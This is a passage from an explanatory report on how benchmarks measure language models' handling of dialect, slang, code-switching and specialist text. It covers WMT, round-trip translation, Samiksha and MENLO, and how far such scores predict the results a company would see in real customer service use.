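BOUQuET's social media posts are imitations, but other researchers have long used real ones. *CULTURE-CMT* (2026), a benchmark for social media translation, cites the early example of MTNT, a test of "noisy" text that Michel and Neubig published in 2018.

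The best-known current tests come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes the 2025 edition, which covered 32 language pairs and four domains. One domain was social network posts, which the organisers collected with screenshots because a screenshot can supply context that a short post lacks. Another was speech, provided as automatic transcripts.

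The 2026 edition again includes news, social media and speech, along with software text. According to *ESTS at WMT26* (2026), the instructions differ by domain. Systems have to translate news in a formal journalistic style and social media posts in an informal one, and they have to leave usernames, links and hashtags in the posts unchanged. Varying the instructions this way is closer to how people use translation than giving a single instruction for every text.

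A low score in the speech domain may come from colloquial language or from speech recognition errors, since the transcripts contain both. A system that handles typed chat well could still do badly if the transcript has "other" where the speaker said "order".

*North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the company Cohere, gives results on the 2026 test for a model that Cohere finished before the test came out. It says that the best systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test, and that the new test is much harder. Its main results average the domains within each group of languages, so they can't show whether posts and speech are harder than news, the comparison the Cairo company would want. The difference in difficulty between the two tests can't show this either, because their texts differ in many ways.

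The report also cites a 2025 evaluation in which two leading learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer agreed well with human judgments. Cohere used strong language models as judges instead. Meta still recommends MetricX for BOUQuET, along with chrF++. The disagreement matters most for the best systems, whose remaining errors are more likely to be in tone than in plain meaning.

Relying on general metrics is a particular weakness in tests of slang. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) criticises an earlier set of 2,858 Chinese–English posts for using only xCOMET, without checking features specific to social media. A translation can convey a post's general meaning but miss the joke, so the new benchmark also assesses whether translations preserve tone and platform slang.

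### Specialist language

Specialist text is difficult for almost the opposite reasons. Andrews and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of English sentences. Conversations and fiction were the easiest and had the most varied grammar. News and encyclopaedia text was harder, though its grammar was more uniform. The researchers suggest that specialised terms and names make this text difficult. A model could therefore do well on medical leaflets because it knows the vocabulary, but still misread a patient's half-finished question.

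Specialist terms also make tests harder to build. Alastruey and colleagues found that 54% of the texts in NLLB-Seed, an older training set, were difficult to translate, compared with about 10% in their own dataset. They suspect the cause is technical or obscure terminology, which volunteers without specialist knowledge may be unable to translate. If the reference translation of a legal or medical sentence is poor, a model can then score lower for using the right term.

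The most direct attempt to compare domains is NLLB-MD, a set of chat, news and health translations that Meta commissioned alongside FLORES-200. Researchers can use it to check whether a system that does well on news also does well on chat in the same language. Because each domain has different sentences, checking whether the same system scores highest in each is safer than comparing BLEU scores across domains.

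NLLB-MD labels texts by domain but not by register, so a text labelled "health" could be a hospital's advice on dehydration or a parent's message that the baby "hasnt had a wet nappy since last nite". A model needs correct terminology for the advice, but for the message it has to recognise a possible emergency in ordinary, badly typed words. The romanised triage messages in *Script Gap* mostly test this second skill, so a good score on medical exam questions would be poor evidence of it.

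Software text is a kind of specialist language that is easier to test. In the WMT26 version, a system must translate the visible wording in a data file and leave the field names and placeholders unchanged. If the Cairo company's template reads "Your order {order_id} is on its way", a translation that alters {order_id} will break the message, however good the Arabic is. A program can check for such changes without a reference translation or an Egyptian reader, but it can't check whether the rest of the sentence sounds like something a delivery company would send.

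## Whether benchmark scores predict results in conversation and community use

The Cairo company will receive some mixture of standard, dialectal and code-switched messages. How well a model serves its customers depends on the model's score for each kind of message and on how many of each kind they send. The calculation is a weighted average:

performance in use = the sum, over all kinds of message, of share × score

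The shares must add up to 1, and the scores must measure the same task on the same scale. In this invented example, a company is choosing between two models:

| Kind of message | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 90 | 86 |
| Dialectal | 40% | 80 | 84 |
| Code-switched | 30% | 70 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 80.0 | 83.4 |

Model A's weighted average is 80 (0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 70), and model B's is 83.4 (0.3 × 86 + 0.4 × 84 + 0.3 × 80). Model A leads by 4 points on the standard benchmark, so a company that looked only at that score would pick the model that is 3.4 points worse in use.

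Rough shares are often enough to choose a model. If dialectal and code-switched messages keep their ratio of 4 to 3, model A does better only when standard messages make up more than about 62% of the total. A company that knows its share of standard messages is between 20% and 40% can choose model B. If one model leads on every kind of message, the shares don't affect the choice. This may well be the usual case, since reversals like the one in Jinghpaw seem to be uncommon. The company would still need the shares to know how good a service to expect.

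The average also hides differences between customers. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, model A answers 90% of standard messages correctly but only 70% of code-switched ones, and some customers code-switch all the time.

### Estimating the shares

Companies seldom publish their chat logs, which contain names, addresses and complaints, and a new service has no logs. Software can't reliably count how many messages are of each kind, because language identifiers rarely recognise text that mixes languages. Messages that customers sent to human staff are a reasonable substitute, but people may write differently to a chatbot. The Korean students, for example, switched languages much more often when their AI partner seemed to understand Korean.

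A company can still estimate the shares without keeping much personal data. It could draw 400 messages at random from several weeks, remove names, addresses and order numbers, and ask two employees who already handle customer messages to label each one, then delete the sample and keep only the totals. With 400 messages, an estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is accurate enough for the invented example. The scores are a bigger problem, because with 200 test messages of one kind, a score of 80% has a margin of about 5.5 points, more than the 4-point differences between models A and B. Testing both models on the same messages makes the comparison more precise, for the same reason that matched pairs do.

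If the company can test the models on a random sample of its own messages, it doesn't need to know what share of its traffic each kind of message makes up. Each kind appears in the sample about as often as in the full traffic, so a plain average over the sample already has roughly the right weights. The company needs the shares only to weight scores that others have published.

*Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) uses data for which the shares are known. The messages came from two Nairobi WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV, moderated by a medical facilitator. The members wrote in English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang that blends the two with local languages. Researchers have to request access to the data because the subject is sensitive.

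Annotators labelled the language of every word. Leaving aside names and other words that fit no category, 47% of the 3,719 messages were entirely in English, 10% entirely in Swahili and 40% mixed. But Ochieng and colleagues had dropped every message of fewer than three words, over two-fifths of the original 6,556. Very short messages leave little room to switch languages, so the share of mixed messages in the whole chat was probably lower.

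Seven models, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, labelled each message as positive, negative or neutral, partly to alert the facilitator to negative messages. Mistral 7B had the highest overall F1, just ahead of GPT-4. However, 94% of the messages were neutral and the study weighted F1 by the number of messages in each class, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored about 0.91 without finding any negative messages. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were the best at finding those.

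English-only messages made up nearly half of the traffic but only 28 of the 137 negative messages. The other 109 contained Swahili, Sheng or mixed words. A service like this should weight its scores by how often each kind of message occurs and how much a mistake on it would matter.

The correct label isn't always obvious either. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), which covers similar Kenyan messages, describes a teasing message in Swahili and Sheng that could pass for a friendly joke. The annotators labelled it negative despite the laughter because they saw ridicule in it.

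### Round-trip translation and user ratings

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared benchmark scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into Elo ratings. The further apart two models' ratings are, the more likely a user is to prefer the higher-rated one.

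The study compared six model variants: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer.

| Test | What it contains | Spearman correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | Translated competition maths problems | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | Multiple-choice questions on regional knowledge, from native sources | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | English texts translated into another language and back | 0.94 |

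The reasoning variants did much better than the others on MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE, but LMArena users often didn't prefer them. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure maths and factual knowledge. They report that MT-AIME24 scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on an English maths test, and INCLUDE scores at 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test. When they went through one Qwen model's errors, they found that all its mistakes on MT-AIME24 in French, Russian and Thai were failures of reasoning, with no sign that it had misunderstood the question. INCLUDE wasn't translated from English, so using native questions isn't enough to make a test predict what users like.

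In a round trip, a model translates an English text into, say, Korean, and then translates the result back into English. An LLM judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the two English texts. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text needs a score of at least 80 to pass, so a single critical error should fail it. The model's result is the percentage of texts that pass. The method needs no human translation, and the judge only has to read English.

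With six variants, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of one adjacent pair. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree at least this well, so the result is unlikely to be chance. The low correlations are much less certain. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of −0.26 from six models is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.7. The six variants also come from only three families. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and present the correlations as a contrast, to be read with the error analysis.

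The models were deliberately chosen to be similar in strength. Across a wider range of strength, both benchmarks would probably correlate positively with user ratings, because stronger models do better at nearly everything. The narrow range is reasonable for a company deciding between leading models, since those models are also similar in strength.

The 0.94 covers Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, which are all widely spoken and have plenty of training data. The test is also a poor guide for the Cairo company for two reasons. First, the only foreign text the model has to understand is its own, so the test doesn't measure how well it handles a customer's spelling or slang. Second, a round trip can't detect the wrong variety. If a model writes Modern Standard Arabic when it should write Egyptian, the text can still pass because its meaning survives translation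 back into English.

Lost in Translation, the benchmark the researchers published, is harder than the version that produced the 0.94. Models translate 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and back into English. Nobody has shown that scores on these chains predict user ratings. Low scores are also hard to interpret because errors accumulate. Each chain has five translations, so a model with a 90% chance of getting each one right would get the whole chain right only 59% of the time.

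A fifth of the texts are informal, with slang and idioms. The 22 models tested passed 53% of all texts on average but only 31% of the informal ones. Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning scored slightly higher than Gemma 4 31B without it on all texts (73.8% to 73.0%), but much lower on the informal ones (45.0% to 56.9%). This is a real case like that of models A and B, although the informal language here is English slang translated through four other languages.

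### Samiksha, a test built from people's own questions

Bhat, Hamna and colleagues based *Samiksha* on what people in India might ask a chatbot. They interviewed 14 civil-society organisations working in health, law, finance or education, half of which had already launched chatbots, and grouped the responses into eight themes per field, such as maternal health or loans. Karya, which pays people in India for data work, then had native speakers write questions on these themes in ten Indian languages and Indian English.

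The writers had to ask things they wanted to know, and reviewers rejected questions that were too general or sounded like exam questions. One accepted question, in Kannada, comes from someone with diabetes who doesn't feel like taking tablets and asks how to control the disease without them. The final set has 23,785 questions.

Bhat and colleagues describe no rule for or against dialect or code-switching, and they report no separate results for either. Some questions do include everyday language. A Tamil question about marriage law uses spoken verb forms, and a Hindi one about family meals contains the English word "manage" in Hindi script. But such questions aren't labeled, so nobody can calculate a separate score for them to use in a weighted average.

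The models' answers were held to stricter language rules than the questions. The researchers prompted the models to answer only in the language of the question. Raters marked down a Tamil answer partly for mixing in English legal terms and using two scripts. The researchers also left one model out of the human ratings because it answered in Latin letters.

Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of the 14 models that remained out of 17. In one task they rated a single answer from 1 to 3 on its content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. In the other they chose the better of two answers. Four LLM judges did both tasks, using the same criteria. The results diverged most on GPT-5:

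| Who rated, and how | Top model | Place of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 14th of 14 |
| People, choosing between two answers | Gemma-3-27B | 2nd of 14 |
| LLM judges, one answer at a time | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| LLM judges, choosing between two answers | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that the judges reward patterns in GPT-5's answers that people don't value. But people also gave two very different verdicts on the model, and they nearly agreed with the judges when they compared answers directly.

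The rating form may explain much of this. Raters score each answer separately for content and language, giving 3 if they tick no faults, 2 for one and 1 for two or more. GPT-5 tended to write long answers full of jargon. A rater could tick several faults in such an answer and still prefer it to a shorter one that left out something important. The single-answer averages were also close together, from 2.68 for the best model to about 2.43 for GPT-5, so the exact order of many models means little.

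Overall, the human and automated rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.27. With examples of human ratings in its prompt, one automated judge, Sarvam-M, ranked the models much more like people did and moved GPT-5 from first place to sixth. The automated judges also gave English answers a clearly higher average than Hindi ones (2.74 against 2.60), while people scored Hindi slightly higher (2.65 against 2.61).

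Samiksha found some failures that a translated exam would have missed. Models answered several Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh. When asked about paying an electricity bill, one recommended Bangladeshi payment apps instead of Indian ones, though its Bengali may have been perfect. But the models weren't told where the user lived, so a fairer test would have included the location, as a real service often could.

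Samiksha doesn't settle whether benchmark scores predict results in practice, because the researchers didn't compare its rankings with those of a translated benchmark. Samiksha also consists of single questions and answers, so a model has little chance to ask about a person's situation before giving advice. Health experts at a workshop for the project wanted chatbots to do this.

### MENLO and the quality of replies

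*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) used a more controlled design in more languages. The researchers, most of them at Meta, started from English templates. One describes a stay with a host family during a local holiday and asks what preparations a guest might help with. Native speakers translated the templates into 47 language varieties and filled in local names and holidays. Language models wrote two replies to each of the 6,423 prompts. At least three people rated each pair for fluency, tone, how well the tone suited the place, or local factual accuracy, depending on the prompt.

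The 47 varieties include romanised Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic, but not Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script. Many of the Cairo customers write in the same romanised script, which tests of replies rarely include. But the prompts are professional translations from English, and Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers express themselves.

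The raters agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a pilot, even the researchers had struggled to agree on tone in languages they spoke themselves, so they wrote more detailed instructions and screened the raters. The high agreement makes the results easier to repeat, but it may partly reflect training, and ordinary users judge whether a reply sounds right without a checklist.

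LLM judges did worse than the human raters. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict (a win for either reply, or a tie) in 42% of pairs when it graded the replies separately and in 59% when it saw them together.

LLM judges can also overestimate improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write more natural replies and compared it with the original in ten languages. People rated the trained model 0.36 points higher on the five-point scale. An LLM judge that the team had trained on human ratings put the gain at 0.86 points, more than twice as much.

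### Community tests and fixed benchmarks compared

Community tests are expensive, but perhaps less than one might expect. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot for Samiksha, in which workers earned 10 rupees per question and 20 per rating. At those rates, the questions and ratings in the full study would cost about 3.2 million rupees, or less than $40,000. Coordinators, reviewers and training would add to this. The Cairo company could manage with far less. If three people each rated two models' answers to 400 messages, they would make 2,400 ratings, which would take 80 hours at two minutes each. Once built, a multiple-choice test costs much less to run again.

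A multiple-choice test is also easier to repeat, because the marking never changes. Human ratings depend on who gives them and on the form they fill in, as the GPT-5 results show. Questions can also leak into training data once a company sends them to a commercial model. Bhat and colleagues tested mostly open models for this reason, which makes their results less useful to a company that wants to compare commercial ones.

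Fixed parallel tests are better for comparing a model's performance across languages. Samiksha uses different questions and different raters in Punjabi and Kannada, so a higher score in Punjabi doesn't show that a model's Punjabi is better than its Kannada. This matters to a developer deciding which language to improve next, but it matters little to the Cairo company, which only has to choose the best model for its own customers.

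A community test reflects its participants, who may differ from the people who will use the service. The 15 workers in Samiksha's pilot were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 had more than a high-school education, and all used chatbots regularly. A 60-year-old farmer using a chatbot for the first time might ask about different things, in less standard language. The civil-society organisations helped bring in the concerns of poorer and rural communities by suggesting topics, but they didn't write the questions.

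Members of the public also can't judge everything. Workers in the pilot found it hard to tell whether medical answers were correct, so workers in the full study were asked whether they would trust an answer. That is a fair question to ask users, but a persuasive but wrong answer about diabetes could score well. A health service would also need doctors to check the facts. The Cairo company can check most of its answers against its own delivery records.

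A sensible compromise is to use a fixed benchmark to rule out weak models and catch updates that make a model worse, then test the remaining candidates on real messages. The benchmark is cheap enough to run after every update, while a company may only be able to afford testing on real messages once or twice a year.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, the Indian government announced a set of voluntary agreements called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit (Fortune, 2026). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian organisations (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI) as signatories.

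They made two pledges, summarised in *The Big Picture* by the consultancy The Asia Group. One is to improve how companies assess AI systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. The other is to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use AI.

The usage figures could supply some of the missing shares if companies broke them down by dialect, script and code-switching. But the Indian IT ministry seems to have had evidence on jobs, skills and productivity in mind, judging by its description quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

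In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the multilingual pledge as a massive step forward, but note that it isn't binding and warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise. Going by The Asia Group's summary of the pledge, a company could arguably meet it by translating another exam into ten languages, which wouldn't help customers who write in dialect.

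Bhatia and colleagues want companies to test models in the setting where people will use them. For example, a service that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog should be tested on reproductive health questions that reflect conditions in the Philippines. They also call for independent testers and regular publication of detailed results.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process. That scheme is also voluntary, and it was under revision in March, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). It is hard to credit the pledge with any particular evaluation so far. Microsoft, one of the signatories, helped build Samiksha, but its pilot began in June 2025, eight months before the summit.
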